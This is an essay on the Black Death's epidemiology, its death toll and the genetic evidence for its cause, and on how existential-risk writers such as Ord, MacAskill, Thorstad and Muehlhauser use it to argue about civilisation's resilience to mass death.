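# What the Black Death and other historical pandemics imply for existential risk

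## The Black Death and the terms used to measure catastrophes

The Black Death was a pandemic of plague that spread through Europe, western Asia and North Africa between 1346 and 1353. Estimates of its death toll in Europe usually range from 30 to 60 per cent of the population, which puts it among the deadliest events on record. People at the time called it the "great pestilence" or the "great mortality"; the name "black death" entered English only in the eighteenth century. Plague kept returning to Europe for some four centuries, and historians call this series of outbreaks, beginning with the Black Death, the second plague pandemic. Nield (2026), in *New Study Shows What Really Happened After The Black Death*, describes how a team led from the University of Tartu in Estonia redated 75 plague genomes and traced these outbreaks into the eighteenth century.

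Writers on existential risk, who study how humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential, use the Black Death to judge how large a loss of life a civilisation can survive. Understanding their arguments requires some medical history and a few definitions.

### The disease

Plague is an infection with *Yersinia pestis*, a bacterium that lives mostly in small mammals and their fleas. *Measuring the Black Death*, an essay by the global health researcher Saloni Dattani, gives the textbook account. A flea takes in the bacterium with the blood of an infected rat. The bacteria multiply and block the flea's gut, and when the flea next feeds, it brings some up into the bite. Infected rats die within days and whole colonies within weeks, and the fleas then turn to the nearest humans. The bacteria drain from the bite into a lymph node, often in the groin or armpit, which swells into the painful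 lump, or bubo, that gives bubonic plague its name.

Plague also has two rarer, deadlier forms. In septicaemic plague, the bacteria multiply in the blood. In pneumonic plague, they infect the lungs, and the patient can pass the disease directly to other people by coughing. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Plague* (2026) gives a death rate of 30 to 60 per cent for untreated bubonic plague and 100 per cent for the other two forms. Common antibiotics cure all three if treatment starts early enough. The disease still exists, and most human cases reported between 2019 and 2025 came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Madagascar.

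Researchers still do not know how much of the medieval epidemic passed through rats. Some think that human fleas and body lice carried much of it, partly because plague spread so fast and reached places, such as inland Norway, where archaeologists find few traces of rats. Brown University's *Plague Historians in Lab Coats* summarises a 2011 review in which the historian Lester Little advised colleagues to stop focusing only on the black rat and its flea, since many other mammals and fleas can sustain plague.

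### The course of the pandemic

The earliest victims yet linked to the pandemic were buried in a cemetery near Lake Issyk-Kul, in what is now Kyrgyzstan. Unusually many tombstones there are dated 1338 or 1339, and some give "pestilence" as the cause of death. Spyrou, Musralina and colleagues (2022), in *The source of the Black Death in fourteenth-century central Eurasia*, tested the remains of seven people from this cemetery and a neighbouring one, and found plague DNA in three. Two of the three had enough DNA to reconstruct the bacterium's genome. It was a direct ancestor of the strain that killed Europeans a decade later, and differed from it by two small mutations. The older strains most closely related to it are found today in the same mountains, mostly in marmots, so a local origin is likely, though the animals that carry them may have ranged more widely in the past.

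How plague got from there to the Black Sea is unclear. By 1346 it had broken out in the army of the Golden Horde, the Mongol state north of the Black Sea, which was besieging the Genoese trading port of Caffa in Crimea. It then travelled mainly by ship. It reached Constantinople in the summer of 1347, Alexandria and Sicily that autumn, and Marseille by November. During 1348 it spread through Italy, France and Spain, crossed to England, killed more than a third of the people of Cairo, and arrived in Mecca with the pilgrims. A ship brought it to Norway in 1349. It reached northern Russia in 1352 and Moscow in 1353, so its path through Europe formed an arc that ended not very far from where it had started.

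The University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events* describes an explanation that the historian Martin Bauch and the geographer Ulf Büntgen proposed in 2025 for why the Black Death reached Europe in 1347. Tree rings from the Pyrenees point to cold, wet summers in 1345, 1346 and 1347, probably caused by one or more volcanic eruptions around 1345. Harvests failed around the Mediterranean. Venice, Genoa and Pisa staved off famine by buying grain from the Golden Horde, and the grain ships most likely carried infected fleas. Tree rings and documents support the bad summers and the grain purchases, but the fleas are an inference. Milan and Rome, which did not need imported grain after 1345, seem to have escaped the plague, which counts in the theory's favour.

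Iceland, Greenland and Finland did so too, according to Dattani. People there lived in small, scattered communities with little outside trade. Historians have also found no firm evidence that the Black Death reached India or China in these years. It was enormous but probably regional, which matters a good deal when estimating the share of humanity it killed.

### The dispute over the cause

In 1894 the bacteriologist Alexandre Yersin identified the plague bacterium in Hong Kong, at the start of the third plague pandemic. Scientists soon assumed that the same microbe had caused the Black Death, and few people questioned this for most of a century. In the 1980s the entomologist Graham Twigg compared what he knew of the rat flea with accounts of the Black Death in England and found that the climate did not suit the insect. He suggested that anthrax was the cause. The historian David Herlihy,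 who knew the continental chronicles well, was struck that none mentioned dead rats. The demographer Susan Scott and the zoologist Christopher Duncan proposed that the cause was an extinct virus resembling Ebola.

The historian Samuel Cohn went furthest in separating the Black Death from modern plague. *The Black Death* (Cohn, 2002) argued that modern plague leaves people with no natural immunity, whereas western Europeans adapted quickly to the disease of 1348 and did so for at least a hundred years. It also argued that the two diseases differed in their signs, symptoms and spread. Defenders of the plague diagnosis had replies to most of the doubts. Trading ships could explain the speed of the Black Death, better food and housing could explain the lower death rates of modern plague, and chroniclers may never have seen sick rats because they tend to hide. None of this was decisive, since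 both camps were diagnosing a disease from descriptions by people who did not know about bacteria.

Ancient DNA offered a way to settle whether plague caused the Black Death, but it took time. In 1998 a group in Marseille reported plague DNA in the tooth pulp of people who had died about 400 years earlier, and it later reported the same in a fourteenth-century grave in Montpellier. Critics suspected laboratory contamination, and other teams looked for the bacterium in northern European graves and did not find it.

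Haensch, Bianucci and colleagues designed their 2010 study, *Distinct Clones of Yersinia pestis Caused the Black Death*, to meet those objections. They sampled 76 skeletons from mass graves at five sites, in England, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy, and ran two independent tests, one for the bacterium's DNA and one for a protein from its outer coat, which survives burial better than DNA does. They found the DNA in ten people, from the English, French and Dutch sites, and the protein at all five sites. The same tests on 28 people who had died in plague-free times, many of them in the same localities, were all negative. The German and Italian graves date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so they are evidence about later waves of plague, while the other three sites tie the bacterium to the fourteenth century. The strain in the Dutch grave differed slightly from the one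 in England and France, which suggests that plague entered Europe more than once.

A year later another team published a draft genome of the bacterium from victims in East Smithfield, a London cemetery opened for the dead of 1348 and 1349. That ended the argument for nearly everyone. The medieval genome was very close to modern ones, and the team found no mutation to explain why the Black Death killed so many more people than plague does now. They suggested that the difference lay in the people who caught it and the conditions in which they lived. The bacterium that caused the worst pandemic in European history still circulates, and ordinary antibiotics can kill it.

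### Counting the dead

A phrase like "a death rate of 50 per cent" can mean several things, and writers on pandemics do not always say which they have in mind. *Population mortality* is deaths as a share of everyone in a stated area, whether they caught the disease or not. *Case fatality* is deaths as a share of those who fell ill. A simple formula connects them:

population mortality = share of people who fall ill × case fatality

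If 80 per cent of a town catches plague and 60 per cent of the sick die, the town loses 48 per cent of its people. Population mortality from a disease can therefore never be higher than its case fatality. The doubts about the medieval figures are understandable, because a town that lost half its inhabitants to a single outbreak must have had a case fatality of at least 50 per cent, near the top of the range WHO gives for untreated bubonic plague. Nearly everyone in the town must also have caught the disease, unless the deadlier forms were common too.

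A catastrophe's *global share* is its deaths as a share of all the people alive in the world at the time. It depends on both the death rate in the affected area and the share of humanity living there. If a region holds a sixth of humanity and half its people die, the global share is one twelfth, or about 8 per cent. For the people of that region, the event is close to the end of the world, but eleven in every twelve people worldwide are still alive, most of them in unaffected places. By rough estimates, the Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity.

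*Excess deaths* are deaths above the number expected without the epidemic. If a town buries 30 people in an ordinary year and 430 in a plague year, it has 400 excess deaths. Subtracting the deaths that would have happened anyway matters little for a short, violent outbreak, but it has a noticeable effect over the seven years of the Black Death, when many children died young even in good times.

### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

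An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part covers cases in which people survive but can never achieve anything like what they had or might have gone on to have. Permanence is the harder condition to meet, because an event could kill most of the people on Earth and still not qualify if the survivors' descendants recovered after a thousand years.

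*Civilisational collapse* means that a society loses its institutions, trade and technical capacity, whether or not it later recovers. Most of the collapses that historians study were local. A collapse is existential only if it is worldwide and no society ever recovers.

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity without being existential. Forecasters often set the threshold at 10 per cent, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The imaginary region above, with half its people dead, would not meet that threshold. The Black Death killed roughly 10 per cent of humanity, and whether it met the threshold depends on estimates of how many people were alive in 1346 and where they lived.

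These terms measure different things, and a high score on one is weaker evidence about the others than one might expect. A society can lose half its members and keep its courts, farms and church, while another might collapse after losing far fewer if the dead included people it depended on or if it was already fragile. A death toll alone therefore cannot establish whether a civilisation collapsed, which also requires evidence of what happened afterwards.

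### A Malthusian economy

Europe's experience after the plague is easier to understand with the idea of a *Malthusian economy*, named after the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus, in which population growth cancels out gains in income. Almost everyone lives off the land, the supply of good land hardly changes, and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. When better tools or weather raise incomes, more children survive, the same land has to feed more people, and income per head falls back to where it was. Mass death reverses the process. If 100 families farm 1,000 acres and half the families die, the survivors have 20 acres each instead of 10. They can abandon the poorest fields, and landlords who are short of workers have to pay more. The economy shrinks, but the average survivor grows richer. Dattani describes something like this after the Black Death.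 At first crops went unharvested and building stopped, but wages rose, and many survivors moved to the towns to take over the jobs and houses of the dead. In a farming society, we would expect wages to rise after a plague simply because fewer workers share the same land, so higher wages are weak evidence that its institutions coped well.

### Why writers on existential risk turn to the Black Death

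Nobody has observed a human extinction, so we have no record of how often one happens or what causes it. The nearest substitute is the worst catastrophe that people survived and recorded. The Black Death suits this purpose better than most disasters because it killed an extraordinary share of the people in its path, across many states and among followers of two major religions, and historians can follow the surviving societies for centuries.

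Writers disagree about what the Black Death implies for existential risk. Some take it as evidence of resilience, because Europe lost a third of its people or more and its civilisation carried on. They conclude that a pandemic would have to be far worse to wipe out humanity. Others reply that the Black Death and every other known pandemic were too small to be reassuring, because surviving the loss of a tenth of humanity is weak evidence that people could survive the loss of nine tenths. Still others think the historical record covers only natural disease and not an *engineered pandemic*, which starts when someone releases a deliberately altered or created pathogen, by accident or on purpose.

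## The view that surviving the Black Death is evidence of resilience

*To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history’s worst-case scenarios*, an extract from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), examines whether any of the deadliest pandemics on record threatened humanity's long-term future. Ord estimates that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, about one in three Egyptians and Syrians, and 5 to 14 per cent of everyone alive. He writes that civilisation in the regions it struck did "falter, but recover". The deaths changed the fortunes of empires but were "not enough to precipitate a continent-wide collapse". If anything, he thinks, we have reason to expect that civilisation would "make it through future events with similar death rates", even if those rates were global.

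Ord's other main example is the influenza pandemic of 1918, which reached six continents and, by his figures, killed 3 to 6 per cent of humanity, with very little apparent effect on the world's development. The Black Death was probably not global, but its death rate was far higher. No recorded pandemic has combined the reach of the 1918 influenza with the death rate of the Black Death, so Ord has to extrapolate.

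William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, cites the Black Death in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a chapter on whether civilisation could collapse for good. According to a summary by the video makers A Happier World, he thinks the plague did little to hold back Europe's technology or economy, and the population recovered after two centuries. The chapter also cites Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine in ten buildings. Some trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the city regained its population within about a decade.

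MacAskill relies on Ord for his account of the Black Death. The end notes of *What We Owe The Future* cite *The Precipice* for this part of the chapter, so the two books are not independent readings of the history. MacAskill adds that some economic historians think the plague sped up later growth, because more expensive labour gave people more reason to invest and innovate.

### From the fourteenth century to the present

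Spelled out in full, the reasoning has five steps:

1. The Black Death killed a quarter to a half of the people in a large region within a few years.
2. Those people were poor, and did not know what caused the disease or how to treat it.
3. Their civilisation came through and later flourished.
4. Modern societies are richer and know far more, so they would also survive losing a quarter to a half of their people.
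5. They would survive it even if every region suffered the loss at once.

The claims about the fourteenth century are observations, though some are firmer than others. Historians still disagree about the death rate. Joao Fabiano's *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, a background report for MacAskill's book, gives a range of a quarter to two thirds of Europeans. It is beyond dispute that people at the time didn't know what caused the plague. Ord points out that even 200 years ago, a leading Western theory blamed epidemics on a kind of gas.

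Recovery is harder to assess because it can mean several things. In population, Europe recovered slowly. The University of Oxford's *The Black Death and European Expansion* cites evidence from France, Scandinavia and Egypt that populations stayed at about half their former size until around 1500. But by the mid-fifteenth century the Portuguese had conquered Ceuta in Morocco and were exploring the coast of West Africa, while Basque and English crews were pursuing whales and cod farther into the North Atlantic. Europe could pay for such voyages even with half its former population, so it had clearly kept much of its capacity to organise. This seems better evidence for Ord's view than the eventual return of the population.

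Applying the Black Death's example to modern societies relies on an analogy that is weaker than it first appears. Ord lists ways we are better protected than our ancestors: improved health, sanitation and medicine, a scientific understanding of disease, and public health bodies that can coordinate a response. Most of these make it less likely that a pandemic would kill half of us. But the argument starts from the assumption that half of us have died, so what matters is whether the survivors can grow food and keep water and power running, and antibiotics do little to help with that. A medieval village that lost half its people still had others who knew how to plough. Nick Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, raises a similar worry about science. Research depends on skills that scientists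 pass on in person, and the most innovative work happens in fairly few places. If a catastrophe hit those places hardest, progress might stall for decades.

The final step, from one region to the whole world, is an extrapolation. If the Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity, a worldwide loss of a quarter to a half would be two and a half to five times as large a share. It would still leave between four billion people, roughly the population in the mid-1970s, and six billion, roughly the population around 2000. MacAskill's notes give a good reason for caution about such comparisons, which he credits to Matthew van der Merwe. MacAskill was healthy at the age of six, when he weighed twenty kilograms, but he would die if he dropped to that weight now. Similarly, civilisation worked well with four billion people in the 1970s, but its institutions and supply networks had grown to match that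 population, and it had not just lost half its people.

### What the view does not claim

Ord and MacAskill ask whether civilisation would survive and recover from a catastrophe, not how bad it would be for those who lived through it. At the lowest death rate Ord considers, a worldwide repeat of the Black Death would kill about two billion people. MacAskill writes in his notes that he picked examples of strikingly fast recovery, and that readers should not lose sight of the suffering involved. Photographs of Hiroshima taken years after the war still show large parts of the city in ruins. Because he chose the examples for their speed, they can show that fast recovery is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

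Ord also limits the reassurance to natural pandemics. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), he discusses his estimate that natural pandemics have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and they kill their hosts only to the extent that this helps them spread, whereas a person might set out to kill as many people as possible. MacAskill makes the same distinction. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he worried that advances in biology could eventually let someone create a pathogen that could kill everyone.

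Even for natural disease, Ord relies mainly on humanity's survival for some 2,000 centuries, rather than on the Black Death. He argues that humanity could hardly have lasted that long if natural extinction risks were high. But he also asks whether the past might give "false comfort", since the population is now far larger, farm animals are kept in crowded conditions and people travel long distances quickly. He finds it hard to say whether these changes outweigh the improvements in medicine and public health.

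### Thorstad's stronger conclusion

In *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of essays arguing that many estimates of existential risk are too high, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes Ord's passage on the plagues and says he drew a similar lesson, but he gives it more weight than Ord does. He thinks the historical pandemics suggest "surprising resilience", and that anyone who thinks a natural pandemic might end civilisation for good needs to give a positive argument. He does not find one in *The Precipice*. Ord says most of the remaining risk comes from a worldwide collapse followed by a failure to rebuild, but Thorstad objects that this only describes what Ord would need to show. He therefore doubts even Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000.

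Thorstad illustrates how high that figure might be by asking us to imagine 10,000 repeats of COVID-19, and doubts that anyone would expect even one of them to be an existential catastrophe. A reader replied that we should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, ask how many would kill more than half or 90 per cent of those infected, and then consider what would happen in those cases. The reader seems right, because nearly all the risk must come from pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19.

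Thorstad is more convincing when he says that Ord gives little support for his own estimate. But the Black Death cannot support a much lower estimate either. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in a million would both have expected Europe to survive 1348, so its survival hardly helps us choose between the two estimates.

### How much one survived disaster can tell us

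A rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows roughly how much we can learn from a single case. If we know only that something has succeeded *n* times in *n* attempts, the rule puts the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If we count Europe's survival as one attempt, the chance is two in three, which is not very reassuring when the stakes are this high. A defender of Ord could reply that the plague struck dozens of kingdoms and cities, each with its own rulers and laws. If we count twenty of them as separate successes, the chance rises to 21 in 22, or about 95 per cent. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, since these societies were not independent tests. They traded with one another, farmed in similar ways and mostly shared a church.

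Not every society recovered well from the plague. According to an overview of the plague centuries published by Oxford University Press (2021), England modernised, but Ireland slid back to its condition of the 1150s and Mamluk Egypt's economy collapsed as the Nile irrigation system decayed. Both cases are compatible with Ord's claim that Europe suffered no continent-wide collapse. But he counts the Egyptian dead when measuring the size of the shock, so it seems fair to count what later happened to Egypt when judging the recovery. The historian Thomas Asbridge goes further, arguing in a new history of the Black Death that parts of the Muslim world suffered the worst repercussions. The book's reviewer in the New Statesman (2026) calls this quite a challenge to establish, given how large and fractured that world was.

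In a lecture comparing the plagues of the second, sixth and fourteenth centuries, the historian Ian Morris set out to explain why some led to collapse and others did not. Jim Terry, replying to Beckstead's essay, points to the Mongol conquests, which he believes did lasting damage to science in the Islamic world, and to the fall of the western Roman Empire, which set back technology without an especially large direct death toll. If Terry is right, the number of deaths does not reliably predict whether a society falls. This partly supports Ord, because mass death alone need not bring down a civilisation, but it also means that a future pandemic with the same death rate as the Black Death could turn out very differently.

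The evidence so far doesn't cover any shock larger than the Black Death. Medieval Europe survived losing half its population, so its breaking point, if it had one, was higher than that, but we can't tell how much higher. The existential risk writer Luke Muehlhauser has suggested a threshold. Fabiano finds fairly good genetic evidence that the human population outside Africa shrank by 40 to 90 per cent tens of thousands of years ago, though some studies dispute this. Even if it happened, the decline took hundreds of generations, and the survivors were foragers with no cities or states to lose.

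### A disaster with an outside

A further objection to extrapolating from a regional disaster to a global one is that medieval Europeans could still trade with unaffected regions, and could have relearned from them any techniques they lost. Within Europe, plague did not strike everywhere at once, and a town that lost half its workers could attract others from the countryside. Hiroshima could likewise draw on the rest of Japan.

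A worldwide pandemic might leave no unaffected region to help the others. Aircraft could carry the disease to every continent within weeks, and every country would be short of doctors and engineers at the same time. The Black Death is also weak evidence about permanent collapse. If Europe had collapsed in 1350, civilisation would have carried on in Asia and might later have spread back, so even the worst outcome in Europe would have fallen far short of an existential catastrophe.

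The best reply is that outsiders seem to have done little to rebuild Europe. Its population would not have stayed so low until about 1500 if immigrants had replaced the dead, and its neighbours in Egypt and Syria were losing a third of their own people. Outsiders can also make things worse. In the century after 1492, invasion and disease together devastated the peoples of the Americas, and Ord says we cannot rule out that more than 90 per cent of them died. A pandemic that weakened every country at once might leave fewer of them able to conquer the rest. These points partly answer the objection for labour and government, but they are less convincing for specialised goods such as medicines and machine parts, which modern societies import and medieval villages hardly needed.

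Defenders can add that a pandemic kills people but leaves their tools, buildings and libraries standing. A Happier World's summary applies this to an extreme case in which 99 per cent of humanity dies. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would inherit machines and written knowledge, and would probably include some engineers and farmers. In 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez doubts that survivors would fight over supplies until it was too late to restart farming, because past conflicts have petered out when people could not meet their basic needs. Some groups might still destroy themselves this way, but humanity would die out only if every group did.

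Beckstead accepts much of this and guesses that recovery from a global catastrophe is significantly more likely than not. He is less sure that the survivors would regain the rapid scientific and social progress of recent centuries. The Black Death came before that progress began, so it could not have interrupted it. He compares us to someone with little experience of saplings who wants one to grow into a great redwood. If the sapling lost 40 per cent of its branches, it might live, but its owner could not be confident that it would reach its full height.

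### The facts on which the view depends

Much of the disagreement depends on questions historians can investigate, such as how many Europeans died. A higher death toll makes the precedent more reassuring, because surviving the loss of half the population is stronger evidence of resilience than surviving the loss of a quarter. The same is true of the share of people killed worldwide. If plague also devastated India and China, there were fewer unaffected outsiders, and the fourteenth century is a better model for a worldwide disaster. It also matters whether plague caused the decline of Egypt and Ireland or merely came before it. Medieval evidence cannot settle whether modern systems for food, power and medicine would keep working after losing half the people who run them.

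## The view that past pandemics were too small to reassure us

Ord and Thorstad emphasise that societies carried on through the plague centuries despite terrible losses. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, studied much the same record and found it less reassuring. His *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a personal project, asks how much life improved after industrialisation, whether anything else in recorded history changed life as much, and how many deaths it might take to undo the gains.

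Researchers at the RAND Corporation took a similar approach in the 1960s, when they studied past disasters to estimate the long-term effects of nuclear war. Jack Hirshleifer's *Disaster and Recovery* (1966) used the Black Death in western Europe as a case study of recovery and traced its effects through the first decade and into the century after.

### Six measures of well-being

Muehlhauser wanted measures of well-being with estimates going back to about 1000 BC, which ruled out happiness and trust because nobody surveyed them until recently. He chose life expectancy at birth, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. Energy use covers all the food, fuel and raw materials that people take from their surroundings, in kilocalories per person per day. War-making capacity is a stand-in for technology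 in general, since a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods. The figures for energy use and war-making capacity come from the historian Ian Morris, who estimated them only for the most developed parts of the West and East.

On Muehlhauser's charts, all six measures stay nearly flat for more than 2,500 years and improve sharply after 1800. Average life expectancy may have shifted by about 5 years before industrialisation, then rose by about 36 years by 2000. Yearly income per person stayed between $90 and $200 (at 1990 prices) until 1800 and reached $6,539 by 2000. Morris scores the West's war-making capacity at 250 in 2000 and that of every society before 1600 below 0.2.

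Muehlhauser calls a change *transformative* if it is about as large as the industrial revolution. A transformative change for the worse would be a "reverse industrial revolution", which would return people to roughly pre-industrial living conditions, or worse, within a century or two. Even a cure for every cancer would not come close to a transformative improvement, because it would add less than three years to life expectancy in the United States.

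He then compared the charts with the deadliest disasters in recorded history. None, including the Black Death, visibly changed the curves for long. The Second World War, which he thinks killed more people than any other event, appears as a small kink in the growth of world population.

### Why the curves are so flat

Some of this flatness comes from how Muehlhauser made the charts. Nobody has yearly figures for medieval life expectancy, so he drew a gently rising line through the range historians consider plausible. He says true data would no doubt show downward spikes for disasters such as the Black Death. He drew the poverty line in a similar way. His democracy data begin in 1800, and he set every earlier year to zero. The world population curve is interpolated from a few scattered estimates. Several of these curves could not have shown the Black Death's effects, however large they were.

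His conclusion therefore relies on what historians say about recovery, and he is too optimistic about Europe. He writes that populations typically made up such losses within a few decades. *Pandemics and cities*, an economic study that compares plague deaths in European cities with the cities' later growth, finds that they took up to two centuries, on average, to regain their former size.

The Black Death is also a poor test of resilience. In 1346 nearly everyone was poor, had a short life expectancy and lived under rulers they had not chosen, so a disaster short of extinction could reverse very little. Income per person could even rise, as it tends to do after a plague in a Malthusian economy. The Black Death could hardly have reversed an industrial revolution that had not yet happened. The fact that it didn't is therefore weak evidence that medieval society was resilient, and even weaker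 evidence about a society that has more to lose.

### The argument from lack of precedent

Muehlhauser concludes that the flat curves do not show that civilisation's course is very hard to change, because no past disaster was large enough to test this. By his estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7 per cent of humanity, slightly more than the conquests of Genghis Khan. He finds no event that killed more than about 10 per cent of humanity within three decades, and none since industrialisation that killed more than about 5 per cent.

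Beckstead had made a similar argument two years earlier. He was replying to people who thought that only extinction mattered for the very long-term future, because humanity would recover from anything less. He thinks catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions are much more likely than extinction, and that civilisation might not fully recover from one. If such a catastrophe were a hundred times as likely as extinction, and one in a hundred did as much permanent damage as extinction, the two dangers would matter equally. These numbers are only an illustration, but Beckstead guesses that the two risks are roughly comparable, with AI as a possible exception.

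The owner of Beckstead's sapling has little experience and doesn't know how saplings work. Muehlhauser quotes the comparison and adopts its reasoning.

How well Beckstead's gardener comparison fits depends on how much we know about the causes of modern growth. David Christian, one of several historians Beckstead asked, pointed out that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact with one another for most of history, yet developed along similar lines at different speeds. He thought that a species able to pass on so much knowledge was essentially bound to learn to use fossil fuels. The four regions give us more cases to learn from than the gardener has, but only one of them had an industrial revolution of its own. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told Beckstead that industrialisation required an unusual scientific culture, without which no country would have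 developed computers or antibiotics. A catastrophe might delay progress by some centuries if Christian is right, but if Mokyr is right, it could destroy a scientific culture that might never return.

The claim that there is no precedent also depends on how one counts deaths. Beckstead's own essay says the Black Death killed 17 to 45 per cent of the world's population, which would be a precedent for a very large loss. Muehlhauser rejects the top of that range because it seems to come from combining several plague pandemics. Terry thinks several other disasters qualify, including China's Wars of the Three Kingdoms and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian, and says each killed 10 to 25 per cent of humanity. Muehlhauser puts the Plague of Justinian at 2.7 per cent, counting only its first wave.

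His limit of three decades also excludes the destruction of the peoples of the Americas after 1492, because those deaths accumulated over centuries. Few disasters did more to end whole civilisations, so a list without it understates how destructive past disasters were.

Even if we accept Muehlhauser's counting, a lack of precedent is a reason for uncertainty in both directions, and it does not provide the positive argument that Thorstad asks for. Beckstead speculates that if science stalled for long enough, another disaster might strike in the meantime, or people might use up the accessible fossil fuels before they found replacements. These mechanisms make permanent damage conceivable, but they don't establish how likely it is.

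### Where the 15 per cent threshold comes from

Muehlhauser nevertheless tries to say how large a loss should worry us. He sets aside the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, because they happened in a mostly Malthusian world, and starts with the worst loss since industrialisation. By his estimates, the First World War killed 0.8 per cent of humanity and the 1918 influenza 3.3 per cent. He treats them as a "double catastrophe" because they came so close together and the war made the pandemic worse. He then multiplies their combined toll by four:

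0.8% + 3.3% = 4.1%

4 × 4.1% = 16.4%, or roughly 15%

*Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) gives a world population of 8.1 billion in 2024, so 15 per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. Muehlhauser's 2017 figure was 1.1 billion.

He calls the factor of four somewhat arbitrary and rounds the result down to avoid "fake precision". A factor of two would put the threshold at about 8 per cent, and a factor of ten at 41 per cent. Nothing in the historical record favours four over two or ten. By his account, the double catastrophe did not come close to reversing modern progress, so we can infer only that the danger starts somewhere higher.

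The starting figure is also uncertain. In a comment on Beckstead's essay, Colin Rust says that crises tend to cluster and that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the influenza and the Second World War. Adding Muehlhauser's 2.9 per cent for the Second World War brings the total to 7 per cent within 31 years, just over his time limit, and four times that is 28 per cent. Rust also thinks the First World War did more lasting harm than its death toll suggests. It killed many scientists, including the physicist Henry Moseley, and Rust recalls that by some measures world trade did not return to its pre-war level until the 1990s.

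Muehlhauser would "start to seriously worry" about civilisation if 15 per cent of humanity died, though he doesn't predict that it would fail at that point. He adds that a smaller loss might be enough, depending on who died, and that a worldwide dictatorship could do comparable harm without killing a billion people. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be horrifying, but it would kill little more than 1 per cent of humanity, a smaller share than the 1918 influenza did. A new pandemic that killed the same share of humanity as the Black Death would kill about 800 million people, still below his threshold, but one that killed people everywhere at the rate the Black Death did in Europe would far exceed it.

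Ord expects civilisation to survive even that. He and Muehlhauser disagree less than it seems, because they are asking about different outcomes. If people fell back to pre-industrial conditions and recovered after three centuries, the change would be transformative in Muehlhauser's sense but not an existential catastrophe.

### Is a growing world easier to derail?

Muehlhauser sets aside the medieval disasters because a fast-growing world may be easier to derail than a Malthusian one. A Malthusian population tends to recover on its own after mass death. *Impacts of demographic catastrophes* (2013) finds only two shocks that might have noticeably disturbed world population growth: the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China and a cluster of five disasters. It concludes that even a 20 per cent displacement would be unlikely to change the long-run trend much. Modern growth has no equally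 simple way of correcting itself, because it depends on research, investment and trade, which do not automatically revive when there is more land per person.

Experience of past disasters may also make populations more resilient. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates as a rough index of population in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They identified 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Populations that suffered more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. If the same is true today, rich countries that have known few disasters may be poorly prepared for a large one. However, low resilience could partly explain why some regions had fewer downturns, because a region with long, deep downturns can have fewer of them in each millennium. The pattern among prehistoric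 farmers and foragers also may not hold in an industrial economy.

On the other hand, a growing economy has a surplus to spend on repairs, whereas people near subsistence may starve after one bad harvest. Growth resumed after both world wars. The medieval economy was also less stagnant than Muehlhauser's charts suggest. In *The false calm before steam*, the economist Brad DeLong quotes the writer Matthew Yglesias, who says that Malthusian population dynamics kept incomes flat while human capabilities grew steadily and supported more people. Measures of well-being per person miss this progress. If Yglesias is right, the world was slowly advancing when the Black Death struck, and the plague did not stop that advance.

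This weakens Beckstead's claim that the plague came too early for us to learn much from it about interrupting progress, but it doesn't refute it. Slow improvements in farming could survive in thousands of villages at once, while modern research is concentrated in far fewer places. The world wars are better evidence about a growing economy, and they suggest that it is resilient, but only to losses well below Muehlhauser's threshold.

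### Damage that the charts would miss

A disaster might also have prevented a rise that would otherwise have happened, and the curves would look flat either way. Terry suggests, half seriously, that without the Plague of Justinian we might be settling Alpha Centauri by now. Muehlhauser calls a prevented rise an "invisible" trajectory change and doubts that one ever occurred. Historians think the industrial revolution needed several conditions at once, so a disaster could have prevented an earlier one only if all the other conditions were already in place. The ancient Greeks had a working steam engine and some modern-style science, yet no industrial revolution followed.

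That is a good reason to doubt that any plague stopped an imminent industrial revolution, but a weaker reason to doubt that one caused a long delay. If the necessary conditions build up slowly, a disaster that destroyed one of them could set industrialisation back by centuries, even if several others were still missing. Muehlhauser says he is not strongly confident in his view, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter.

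The Black Death may have improved long-run trends several centuries later. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2020), a research review by Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, links the plague to the decline of serfdom in western Europe and to Europe's later growth relative to Asia and the Middle East. Muehlhauser considers a similar chain of events, in which the plague helped lead to the Renaissance, the Scientific Revolution and then industrialization, and finds it possible but very speculative. If this happened, the Black Death was transformative after all, but we would still have little reason to expect the next great pandemic to help.

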